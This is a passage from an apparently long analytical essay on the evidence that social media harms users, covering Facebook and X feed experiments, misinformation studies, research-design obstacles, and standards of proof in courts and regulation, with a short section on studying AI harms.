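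Bagchi and colleagues' objection applies most strongly to the finding on exposure to misinformation. It also limits the finding on attitudes, because nobody knows how the chronological feed would have affected them compared with Facebook's ordinary algorithm. It matters much less for the deactivation trial, whose participants returned to Facebook on 4 November. But Meta has not published the timing of most of the measures, so some may have started earlier.

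Other researchers have criticized the collaboration as too hard on Facebook. One of its papers claimed that the feed algorithm increases ideological segregation, meaning conservatives and liberals see different news. A letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), argued that the paper's evidence did not show this for the users and period studied.

### Experiments on X

Newer experiments don't depend on a platform's cooperation. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues had 1,256 American users of X, formerly Twitter, install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they loaded. A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, scored political posts for eight features, such as contempt for the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition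 to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the first three were for baseline measurements. In one trial, the extension then moved hostile posts far down the feeds of half the participants. In a parallel trial, it inserted more hostile posts. The study's preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group on the 100-point thermometer, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder.

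Both confidence intervals only just exclude zero (the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06), so either result alone would be weak evidence. But the two results are similar in size and opposite in direction, as the researchers predicted before collecting the data. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their use of X, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Participants also felt angrier and sadder while reading a more hostile feed, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey. Nobody yet knows whether the change in warmth would have lasted.

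In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users to one or the other for about seven weeks. Because 24 percent had been using the chronological feed before, the experiment could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

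Switching on X's algorithmic feed made users' views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching the feed off had no comparable effect. Neither change altered affective polarization.

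Gauthier and colleagues also found that the algorithmic feed showed 20 percent more conservative posts than the chronological feed and 27 percent more posts from political activists, but 58 percent fewer from news organizations. Users who switched to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. The researchers think switching the algorithm off had so little effect because people had already chosen to follow the accounts it had introduced them to.

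The effect of switching on the algorithmic feed is estimated from the minority who had chosen the chronological feed, and these users were older and better educated than the rest. The result held when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such traits, but they accept that unmeasured differences in personality could still explain part of it.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Change | Dislike of the other party | Opinions |
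|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Leaving for four weeks | No significant effect | Issue polarization 0.10 SD lower |
| Facebook, 2020 | Leaving for five weeks longer than the comparison group | No significant effect | No effect on issue polarization above 0.04 SD |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological feed for three months | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched off for seven weeks | No effect | No significant effect |
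| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched on for seven weeks | No effect | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| X, 2024 | A week with fewer or more hostile posts | About 2 degrees warmer or colder | Not reported |

A chronological feed alters thousands of posts of every kind, whereas Piccardi's extension targeted the posts most likely to make people dislike the other party. Piccardi and colleagues argue that broad changes to a feed have diffuse effects, which makes mixed results more likely. They note that in earlier attempts to reduce polarization, showing people more posts from the other side lowered it in one experiment and raised it in another.

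Nearly all the trials on Meta's platforms removed something from the platform for people who had used it for years. Gauthier and colleagues did the same on X and also found no effect, which is the best evidence that the earlier null results do not rule out harm from the algorithms. They suggest that leaving a platform might have more effect than changing the feed because it also removes the accounts a person has learned to follow. That explanation fits the 2018 Facebook trial better than the 2020 one, in which people left the platform and still became hardly less polarized.

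The platforms differ too. People use X for politics more than they use most other platforms, and its algorithm in 2023 favoured one side. In late 2020, Facebook was trying to suppress election falsehoods, at least for some weeks. Because of these differences, it is unsafe to generalise from any of these trials to social media as a whole.

Findings also depend on which outcome a study measures. People's views on Ukraine can change without a change in how much they dislike the other party. In the X experiment, Republicans and Independents seem to account for most of the shift in views, while Democrats' views hardly changed. If so, the algorithm may have pushed the parties' supporters further apart on issues without making them like each other less. The sample was too small to test this reliably.

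### Who sees false content, and who believes it

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on exposure and concluded that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated in a small fringe who are strongly motivated to seek it out. They think public debate exaggerates both average exposure and the role of algorithms. They also think platforms should answer for what they show to the heaviest consumers, among whom the risk of real-world harm is greatest. Bagchi and colleagues, who dispute the chronological feed trial's comparison with the algorithm, cite this review as an example of how others interpret the trial.

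Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, show why counting falsehoods can mislead. They estimated how 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines had affected Americans' intentions to get vaccinated. Experiments with 18,725 people measured how much particular stories reduced those intentions, and a statistical model extended the results to the remaining links. The researchers then combined each link's estimated effect with how many people had seen it on Facebook:

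total effect = effect per view × number of views

Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per view, but few people saw them. Unflagged stories that encouraged doubt about vaccines, including accurate mainstream reports of rare deaths after vaccination, reached far more people, and their estimated total effect was 46 times as large.

These estimates measure intentions rather than missed vaccinations, and they assume that a story has the same effect in a feed as in an experiment. They are still compatible with the findings of Budak and colleagues, and Duncan Watts is an author of both papers. Outright falsehoods may reach few people while true but misleading stories reach many. Whether misinformation is a large problem then depends partly on whether the word covers accurate headlines that leave a false impression.

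The 2020 deactivation trial is one of the few to measure belief directly. Allcott and colleagues asked participants to distinguish true stories from false ones that had circulated widely. Those who left Facebook did slightly better (0.042 SD), although the result was not significant after adjustment for multiple tests. They were less likely to believe three false claims, including that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. They were also worse at recognizing recent news events (0.098 SD). Users apparently learned more about current events by being on Facebook, but it may also have led some of them to believe falsehoods.

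Fewer people in the group that left believed the claim about fraudulent ballots, but their answers to a general question about whether American elections are free of fraud did not detectably change. People may judge a particular story by what they already think of the electoral system, in which case correcting the story would not restore their trust.

Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024) take the opposite view to Budak. In *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, they argue that some scholars underestimate the danger of misinformation, and they cite the false belief that fraud decided the 2020 election. That belief helped to motivate the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. But politicians and television also promoted the belief, so the attack does not show how much social media contributed.

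Stephan Lewandowsky, one of those critics, also co-wrote *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman et al., 2025), a review of research methods. He and his colleagues object when reviewers take randomized trials as proof that social media does not polarize society, because trials that compare individuals can miss effects that spread from one person to another. They say estimates are least clear for polarization, extremism and voting. They also cite natural experiments on hate crimes and populist support, outcomes that trials of a few weeks rarely cover.

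### How large an effect the trials could have missed

Allcott and colleagues report that affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. Their confidence interval for the effect of leaving Facebook includes reductions of up to 0.062 SD, or about three years of that growth. Piccardi and colleagues also equate their 2.11-degree effect with about three years of rising hostility. The two teams used different measures, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the best-known null result and the best-known positive result differ less than headlines make it seem.

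The Facebook trial rules out a large average effect from five more weeks on the platform, at least among people like its participants, who were fewer than 1 in 500 of the users Meta invited. It cannot rule out that years of use had already made people more hostile, or that Facebook changed politics for users and non-users alike. The Meta feed trials suggest that a chronological feed would not quickly calm partisans, but they don't show how the algorithm had affected them before 2020.

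The X experiments contradict the general claim that feed algorithms have no political effects. But they cannot show that other platforms' algorithms have similar effects, or that X's algorithm still has the effect it had in 2023, because the company can change it at any time.

For premise 1, this evidence is more mixed than the evidence on teenagers. Experiments have largely ruled out some strong claims, such as that a few weeks on Facebook make the average user much more partisan, so observation has settled some questions. It remains unclear how many years of use affect people, and how false content affects the small groups who consume most of it, since an average can hide those effects. Budak and colleagues add that the harms may be more severe in countries outside the United States and Western Europe, but researchers have little data from those countries.

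## Why more than fifteen years of research have not settled the question

Researchers have published thousands of studies on social media without settling the main disputes, and more studies of the same kind might not settle them either. The question is hard to study because users influence one another, their habits build up over years, and the companies that run the platforms control most of the data. These obstacles also matter for premise 2, the claim that whatever kept the social media question open will also keep the question about AI open.

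### Effects that pass from person to person

Social media connects people by design, so a trial that treats each person separately can miss much of what it does.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate this with a US-wide voting experiment on Facebook. Some users saw a message that let them announce that they had voted and showed how many others had. Measured against a group that did not see this information, the message produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends. A study of only the people who saw the message would have missed more than four-fifths of the effect.

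Polarization and the spread of misinformation are also collective outcomes, because they depend on how people respond to one another. The effect on a society can be larger than the sum of the direct effects on individuals, as it was here, but it can also be smaller or even be in the opposite direction. Researchers therefore can't calculate the effect on a society by multiplying the individual effects by a fixed number.

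Spillover also distorts the comparison within a trial. If the message in the voting experiment led recipients' friends in the comparison group to vote, it would have looked less effective than it was. Similarly, someone whom researchers switch to a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and shared.

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, separates two effects that the debate often confuses. Both are averages over a population:

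local effect = outcome if only this person quits − outcome if nobody quits

global effect = outcome if everybody quits − outcome if nobody quits

Felton imagines a teenager, Alice, who quits social media while her friends stay on it. They still show her posts, and if the platform makes them anxious, some of that anxiety may spread to her. If they socialize mainly online, she is also left out. He compares her to the only person who stops smoking in a badly ventilated building full of smokers, but stresses that he is not claiming social media is as harmful as cigarettes. Nearly all the published trials estimate something close to this local effect, whereas the claim that social media damaged a generation's mental health is about the global effect.

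Princeton University and the Indonesian research firm SMRC have tried to measure part of the difference between quitting social media alone and quitting with others. They recruited 1,502 adults in 30 provincial capitals (SMRC, *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental*, 2026). For a month, 399 were to give up social media alone, 701 were to give it up along with any willing adults in their household, and 402 were to keep using it as usual. SMRC concludes that social media harms mental health and that stopping restores it. Felton calls the trial suggestive evidence that people gain more when they quit together. But only about a third of the other household members complied, and most people's friends live elsewhere.

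### Years of use, weeks of abstinence

Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the language app Duolingo to explain hysteresis, which means that removing a cause does not return things to how they were. Suppose researchers test whether the app teaches people anything by picking long-time users at random and stopping half of them from using it for a week. If both halves then spoke equally well, it would be absurd to conclude that the app had taught them nothing.

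Most trials of giving up social media compare users who stop for a few weeks with users who continue. For a 16-year-old who joined at 14, the useful comparison is between two years of use and none, but a typical trial compares two years and three weeks of use with two years of use followed by three weeks off. If the first two years caused lasting harm, both groups have it and the trial cannot detect it. The experiment on X fits this pattern, since switching the algorithm on changed opinions but switching it off did not.

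A better trial would recruit teenagers who have never used social media and let only some of them join, but few such teenagers remain. *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025), a report for the British government, cites figures from the regulator Ofcom showing that 96 percent of British 12- to 15-year-olds own a smartphone and that all those surveyed go online. The few who stay off social media are probably unusual, and researchers who suspect it is harmful could hardly ask children to start using it.

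Effects can also change direction over time. Long-term smokers who stop for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, and the health benefits come much later. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a two-week trial would therefore make smoking look like a safe way to stay slim and calm. Feedback loops make social media's effects harder still to measure. YouTube recommends videos based on what a person watches, the recommendations change what that person likes, and the system then adjusts to the new taste. A measurement at one moment cannot separate the user's original preferences from those the recommendations produced.

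Short trials are still common. CSMaP is running one in 23 countries and plans to have more than 8,000 people cut their screen time for two weeks. It should show whether the effects of a short break differ between rich and poor countries, but it cannot show what years of use have done.

### Unreliable measures of a changing product

Most researchers measure social media use by asking people how much they use it. *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* cites a review of 126 studies of risky behaviour, such as smoking and drinking, in which only five of 235 measures of social media use came from recorded data. In another review, on anxiety and depression, 92 percent of the effect sizes were based on self-reports. But people tend to overestimate how much time they spend on their phones.

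If these errors were random, they would usually make a real association look weaker. But people who feel bad about their phone use may exaggerate it, which would make the association look stronger. In one study, the link between "problematic" phone use and poor mental health was considerably weaker when researchers used time recorded by an app instead of the questionnaire.

Even an accurate count of hours spent on social media would leave out what people saw. An hour of messages from friends counts the same as an hour of posts about self-harm, so averaging their effects could hide serious harm from the self-harm posts.

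Social media platforms keep changing while researchers study them, unlike a car model undergoing crash tests. Two teenagers using Instagram at the same moment see different things, and both will see something different after the next update. Securing funding can take over a year, and a study may take four years or more from start to publication, while TikTok passed 15 million British users in two years. Sometimes the product changes during an experiment, as Facebook's feed did when Meta introduced its emergency measures in late 2020.

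### Companies that control the evidence

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue that a company can distort what is known about its products without faking results. It can publish favourable studies and withhold the others, fund academics who already favour methods and topics that suit it, or decide what outsiders may examine.

Meta found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5 percent of what teenagers with body image problems saw in their feeds, compared with 3.3 percent for other teenagers. In a more recent collaboration with the Center for Open Science, Meta agreed to give four outside laboratories data on teenage users, but the laboratories may not request the content those teenagers saw, so they cannot check whether it predicts later harm. Platforms' terms also often require researchers to delete posts that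 the company has removed, so outside datasets probably understate how much of the worst material people saw.

The choice of statistical test matters too. In a study of Facebook's benefits for wellbeing, Meta's researchers accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that a result at least that strong would occur less than one time in ten if there were no effect. In the 2020 election studies, the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. The estimated fall in Donald Trump's vote among people who left Facebook had a p-value of 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after it, so it did not count as significant. Correcting for many tests is good practice, but it meant that evidence of benefit had to meet a weaker standard than evidence of harm.

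It is hard to say how much research companies have suppressed. Most known cases come from leaks and lawsuits, and employees are more likely to leak findings that alarm them. The leaks show that companies sometimes withhold evidence of harm, but the leaked findings are not a fair sample of what companies know.

Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, see the slow science and the companies' behaviour as parts of one problem. The University of Cambridge summarises what they call a "negative feedback cycle":

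1. Technology companies put too little money into research on the safety of their products.
2. The work falls to independent scientists, who lack the data and the funding to do it well.
3. Those scientists cannot produce strong causal evidence in time.
4. Without that evidence, governments find it harder to regulate.
5. Companies that expect little regulation have even less reason to pay for safety research.

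According to Matias, some executives have allegedly refused to put substantial resources into safety research without certain kinds of causal evidence, which they also decline to fund. He and Orben want governments to break this cycle partly by asking for less evidence before they start testing remedies.

The fourth step is the least certain, because missing evidence may delay regulation but doesn't always prevent it. Although the science was unsettled, Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023 and Australia decided to bar under-16s from social media. The cycle would also work the same way if the products were harmless, so it explains only why evidence is scarce.

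### How the same effect can look trivial and large

An illustrative calculation shows why researchers can agree on a number and still disagree about what it means. Suppose that social media raises teenagers' scores on a depression scale by an average of 0.1 SD. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (80 percent "power") and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. With two groups of equal size, they need:

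people in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. Because the effect size is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, about 6,300 in each group. The 32 trials in Burnell's meta-analysis averaged 173 participants, counting both groups. Trials of that size would usually miss an effect of 0.1 SD, which is one reason for pooling them.

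Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that 5 percent of teenagers score above the threshold for clinical depression. That threshold lies 1.645 SD above the average. If every teenager's score rises by 0.1 SD, the threshold is 1.545 SD above the new average, and about 6.1 percent of teenagers score above it. Among a million teenagers, that would be about 61,000 cases instead of 50,000, roughly a fifth more.

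People who call the effect trivial and people who call it large are both correct, because the first group is thinking about individuals and the second about a health service that has to treat 11,000 more patients. If half the teenagers were exposed, exposure would account for only about 0.25 percent of the variation in scores. A randomly chosen exposed teenager would have a worse score than a randomly chosen unexposed one about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if exposure had no effect. A parent has little reason to worry about a difference that small.

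The second description, unlike the first, assumes that everyone's score rises by the same amount. If one teenager in ten got worse by 1 SD and the rest were unaffected, the average would still rise by 0.1 SD, but 7.1 percent would be over the threshold. If only cheerful teenagers were affected, and they became slightly less cheerful, the share over the threshold would stay at 5 percent. The calculation also assumes that the effect is causal, that it lasts, and that crossing the threshold means becoming ill rather than answering a questionnaire a little differently.

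Estimates from actual studies can be even smaller. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow, Wittenbrink and colleagues, 2025) reports that deactivation in the 2020 trials improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. On the assumptions above, a shift of 0.060 SD would change the number of cases by about an eighth, but whether it would do so in practice depends on which users improved.

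### What would count against harm

If people who believe social media causes harm can blame every null result on spillover, past exposure or a short trial, their claim cannot be tested. This objection is fair even though those obstacles are real.

A null result is still weak evidence against harm. If the true effect were 0.1 SD, a trial with 1,570 people in each group would miss it 20% of the time, or about 70% of the time if spillover halved the measured effect. If there were no effect, the trial would produce a null result about 95% of the time. A null result is therefore somewhat more likely if social media is harmless, even after allowing for spillover, and it should slightly lower the confidence of someone who believes social media is harmful. Many null results should lower it further, unless all the trials share the same flaw.

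Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect the problems they describe to push most estimates of harm towards zero, but accept that some estimates could be too high. For example, participants' expectations can exaggerate the benefits of quitting social media. Adjusting every small estimate upwards for spillover, and none downwards for expectations, would bias the conclusion towards harm.

Each proposed obstacle implies a prediction that could turn out to be false. Felton says that if spillover matters, studies of whole groups should find larger effects than similar studies of individuals. If researchers persuaded entire school years to quit social media, and most pupils complied but gained no more than pupils who quit alone, spillover among schoolmates could not explain why the individual effects are small. If hysteresis matters, so that harm persists after use stops, children who start using social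 media several years later than others should end up in better health than children who only take a break. If slow feedback hides the harm, longer trials should find larger effects.

Because Facebook reached whole colleges, Braghieri and colleagues' estimate of 0.085 SD measures the effect of joining rather than quitting and includes much of the spillover between students. The estimate supports the claim of harm, but it is no larger than the effects found in many trials of individuals. It therefore gives no sign that those trials miss a far larger effect because of spillover, at least among students using Facebook's early version.

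New laws may offer a stronger test. Mathai reports in *Indonesia blocks 4.8 million underage social media accounts* that platforms removed or deactivated 4.8 million suspected underage accounts in the first three months of the country's restrictions on under-16s. Children may keep using social media after an account is closed, so researchers would first have to show that use fell. They should then follow children who never joined, because those who had already used social media for years might not recover. If use stayed low for several years and these children were no healthier than similar children elsewhere, it would be hard to argue that social media does large and widespread harm to young teenagers.

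Even that result would not rule out narrower claims, such as that some content pushes a few vulnerable teenagers towards self-harm. It also would not fully explain the past, since Felton knows of no formal method for working out how much of a national trend came from a single cause. People who say that social media harms teenagers therefore need to specify in advance which teenagers, what kind of use, over how long and by how much, because otherwise no study can prove them wrong.

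### Which obstacles carry over to AI

Company control and rapid change also make AI harder to study, and AI products probably change faster than social media. The model behind a chatbot would change during a four-year study. In *From social media to artificial intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should fix the recurring weaknesses of work on digital harms as they turn to AI.

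Measurement could improve if researchers had access to chatbot records, which contain whole conversations and so provide far more information than a teenager's guess at their daily screen time.

The shortage of unexposed people that hampers social media research applies only partly to AI. According to Ofcom figures from 2024 cited in the British feasibility study, 79 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds used generative AI, compared with 31 percent of adults, so teenagers who had never tried it were already becoming scarce. But every new type of product starts with no users, so a school system or an employer could give some classes or offices access a year before others and compare them. Felton suggests such group trials for generative AI. They are easiest to run before a product spreads, when there is also the least evidence that they are needed.

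How much a harm spills over to non-users depends on the harm. If a chatbot encourages one lonely person to stop seeing friends, most of the effect falls on that person, and a trial of individuals can detect much of it. If chatbots change how schools set homework or how employers hire, people who never use one are affected too, so comparing users with non-users misses part of the effect, as it does for social media. Hysteresis, the persistence of an effect after its cause is removed, will matter more as people use AI for longer. Someone who has let a chatbot do their writing for five years may not write any better after two weeks without it.

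Researchers can also measure an AI model's capabilities, which they cannot do with social media. They can give a fixed version of the model the same request a thousand times without involving any users, so spillover between people, past exposure and self-reports cannot distort the result. They would still have to study harm to users separately.

Premise 2 is therefore strongest for gradual harms spread across many users, such as loneliness or lost skills, where researchers again have to find a small average difference among people who influence one another. It applies much less to an AI-assisted biological attack, which people could recognize without a control group, but only once it had caused damage.

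## How much proof scientists, courts and legislatures ask for

In December 2023, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research on social media and did not find that the studies showed an effect on adolescent health across the population. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided that Instagram and YouTube had harmed one of their users. By then, Australia had barred children under 16 from holding accounts. All three could draw on much the same research, but they were answering different questions, and a mistake would have had different consequences in each case. So whether observation has failed to settle the matter, as premise 1 claims, depends partly on what someone has to decide.

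### Why scientists guard against false alarms

Scientists usually accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 20 percent chance of missing a real effect (80 percent power). The psychologist Jacob Cohen, who popularized the 20 percent figure, reasoned that a false alarm is about four times as serious as a miss. This makes sense within science, because other researchers may waste years building on a false finding, while later studies can still find an effect that one study misses.

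A result can fail a test of statistical significance and still probably be true. For example, people who left Facebook before the 2020 election came to dislike the other party slightly less, but the change was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Someone with no prior opinion who had to bet should still bet on a small fall in dislike rather than a rise.

In *Social Media and Adolescent Health*, a National Academies committee applied the scientific standard of proof. It found potential harms for some teenagers and benefits for others, but declined to infer an effect on the whole population because the research was mostly correlational. The committee still recommended design standards for platforms, better systems for reporting harassment, and more access to company data for researchers. It could recommend these steps without proof of widespread harm because they would be worth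 taking even if the harm turned out to be small.

### What the Los Angeles jury decided

A civil court cannot declare the evidence inconclusive and wait for more studies. It has to find for one side. In most American civil suits, the plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely true than false, a standard that American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence and English lawyers call the balance of probabilities. A simple formula shows why a court might choose this standard:

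probability needed = cost of wrongly acting ÷ (cost of wrongly acting + cost of wrongly not acting)

If making an innocent company pay is as bad as leaving an injured person without compensation, the required probability of liability is 1 ÷ 2, or 50 percent. If convicting an innocent defendant is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the required probability of guilt is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91 percent. Courts don't do this arithmetic, but it explains why criminal trials require stronger proof than civil ones.

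The plaintiff in Los Angeles, known as K.G.M., was a 20-year-old woman who said that using social media as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) lists the seven questions the jurors had to answer about Instagram. The first two were whether Meta had been negligent in designing or operating it, and whether that negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." The other five were about warnings, including whether Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors, and whether its failure to warn them was also a substantial factor in the harm. The jurors answered yes to all seven, and to the same questions about YouTube in *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026).

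In California, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. A civil verdict there needs the votes of only nine of the twelve jurors. The plaintiff's lawyers told MLex, a legal news service, that the jury in K.G.M.'s case split ten to two. According to Fortune (2026), the jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. They awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 percent of each. The punitive damages required stronger proof, because California allows them only on "clear and convincing" evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

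Population studies bear on such a case only indirectly. Suppose exposure multiplies the risk of depression by a ratio R. Among exposed people who are depressed, the share who would not have been depressed without the exposure is:

(R − 1) ÷ R

In the earlier illustration, an average effect of 0.1 SD raised the share of depressed teenagers from 5 to 6.1 percent, a ratio of 1.22. Exposure would then account for about 18 percent of depression cases among exposed teenagers, so a plaintiff with no other evidence should lose. Haidt and Rausch's ratio of 2.65 for the girls who used social media most gives 62 percent, which would be enough to win if that raw ratio were entirely causal. A jury also hears about the plaintiff's history and the company's conduct, which can help either side. The verdict about K.G.M. and the National Academies' conclusion about the population can therefore both be correct.

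### Other cases against Meta

Causation mattered less in New Mexico, where the state sued Meta over what it had told the public. A company can mislead people about a risk even if nobody knows exactly how large the risk is. On 24 March 2026, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading people about the risks to children's mental health and the risk of sexual exploitation. The penalty was $375 million, according to Source NM's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M for youth harm* (2026).

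In the second phase of the case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, ruled in August that Meta's platforms were a "public nuisance", a legal category that traditionally covers things like polluted waterways. He ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million. Of this, $420 million is for treating young people, according to The Korea Times' *Court orders Meta to pay $567 mil. to address kids' mental health* (2026). He also ordered changes to the platforms, such as monthly limits on teenagers' use, according to Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico for teen mental health fund*. Meta said it would appeal against both decisions.

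The largest sum came from a settlement in which Meta agreed to pay the states suing it up to $17 billion over ten years. They reached the deal on 26 August, about a week into a federal trial in Oakland, California. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists the changes Meta accepted for users under 18, including a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. About $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar features and matching the payment between them, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The deal also needed the court's approval. The total rose to about $18 billion as more states and territories joined, according to later reports.

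Meta denied the states' allegations, and the settlement ended the trial before a jury could rule on them. The sum reflects the damages, publicity and executive testimony that Meta thought a trial might bring, so it is poor evidence of how much harm the platforms cause.

YouTube and Meta appealed against the Los Angeles verdict in July, after the trial judge refused to overturn it (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*). News reports on the litigation in November mention no ruling on that appeal. Other cases ended without verdicts. Snap, the last remaining defendant in the second Los Angeles trial, settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements (The Straits Times, 2026, *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*). The first school district chosen for trial had also settled with all the companies (*Snapchat settles with two teens during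 trial*, 2026).

The companies also won on a point of law when a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, as Curley (2026) reports in *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. A plaintiff needs a recognized legal claim as well as proof of harm, so we can't infer much about the science from this ruling either.

### When the remedy restricts speech

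American courts demand much more proof when a government restricts speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Games are protected speech, so California had to show that the restriction was necessary to solve an actual problem. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the state could not show a "direct causal link" between violent games and harm to minors. Most of its studies showed only correlation. Others found small effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. A researcher the state relied on had found similar effects from television.

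California argued that its legislators were entitled to make a prediction from conflicting studies. Scalia replied that the state bore the risk of uncertainty and that ambiguous proof would not suffice. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, would have deferred to the legislature's judgment of the studies. In the similar dispute over social media, both sides accept that the evidence is incomplete but disagree about who should lose because of it.

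Courts do not always apply a standard this strict to laws protecting minors. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied a more lenient test and upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, because states may keep sexually explicit material from minors. Social media laws also cover much ordinary speech. Geraghty and Goldstein (2026) report in *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* that twelve American states have some restriction on minors' use of social media, and that federal courts have fully or partly blocked most of these laws on free speech grounds.

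The same concern limited the New Mexico ruling. Biedscheid found the evidence strong enough to rule that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and to make the company pay, but declined to order changes to the recommendation algorithm. Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026) explains that such an order would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

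### What regulators have to show

How much proof an agency needs depends largely on the wording of the statute it acts under. In the 1970s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline. Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, objected that the agency had not proved that lead from car exhaust harmed anyone. Such proof was hard to obtain because people also took in lead from food, water and paint, and almost everyone was exposed.

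In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court voted five to four to uphold the EPA's order to reduce lead in gasoline. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to control additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the majority held that this meant a risk of harm rather than a certainty. The judges wrote that they would "not demand rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" where a statute is precautionary and the science is uncertain. The agency could combine several kinds of suggestive evidence and accept a lower probability of harm when the harm would be more severe. Such rules later helped produce better evidence. Between 1976 and 1980, the average blood lead level of Americans fell by more than a third as refiners used less lead.

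Four years after *Ethyl*, the Supreme Court gave regulators less leeway in a case about benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had good evidence of leukemia at much higher exposures but little at 10 parts per million. OSHA reasoned that because no level of a carcinogen is known to be safe, the limit should be as low as industry could manage.

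The court rejected the new limit. In the leading opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA first had to show that workers more likely than not faced a "significant" risk under the old one. A one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, he wrote, while a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling gasoline vapor might well be. He allowed the agency to make cautious assumptions that might overstate the danger, and he did not require scientific certainty. OSHA then produced a risk assessment and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987. Requiring this proof improved the evidence for the rule, but it also left many workers under the old limit for seven more years.

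The two cases differ most in what the regulator has to estimate. Under the reasoning in *Ethyl*, a regulator could argue that the several imperfect kinds of evidence Haidt and Rausch present together show a danger to teenagers. Under the benzene standard, it would also have to estimate how many teenagers become ill at current levels of use. That estimate depends on assumptions that researchers still dispute.

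### Australia acts on disputed evidence

Legislatures need not meet any standard of proof unless a constitution imposes one. Australia has no equivalent of the US First Amendment's broad protection of speech. In late 2024 its parliament set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, while researchers were still arguing about whether social media harms teenagers' wellbeing. The law took effect on 10 December 2025 and requires platforms such as TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, and under-16s may still watch YouTube videos without an account.

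More than twenty countries are now considering social media restrictions for minors, according to a sceptical researcher in Hindustan Times' *Can social media bans protect young people's mental health?* (2026). The first results from Australia have therefore attracted attention well outside the country.

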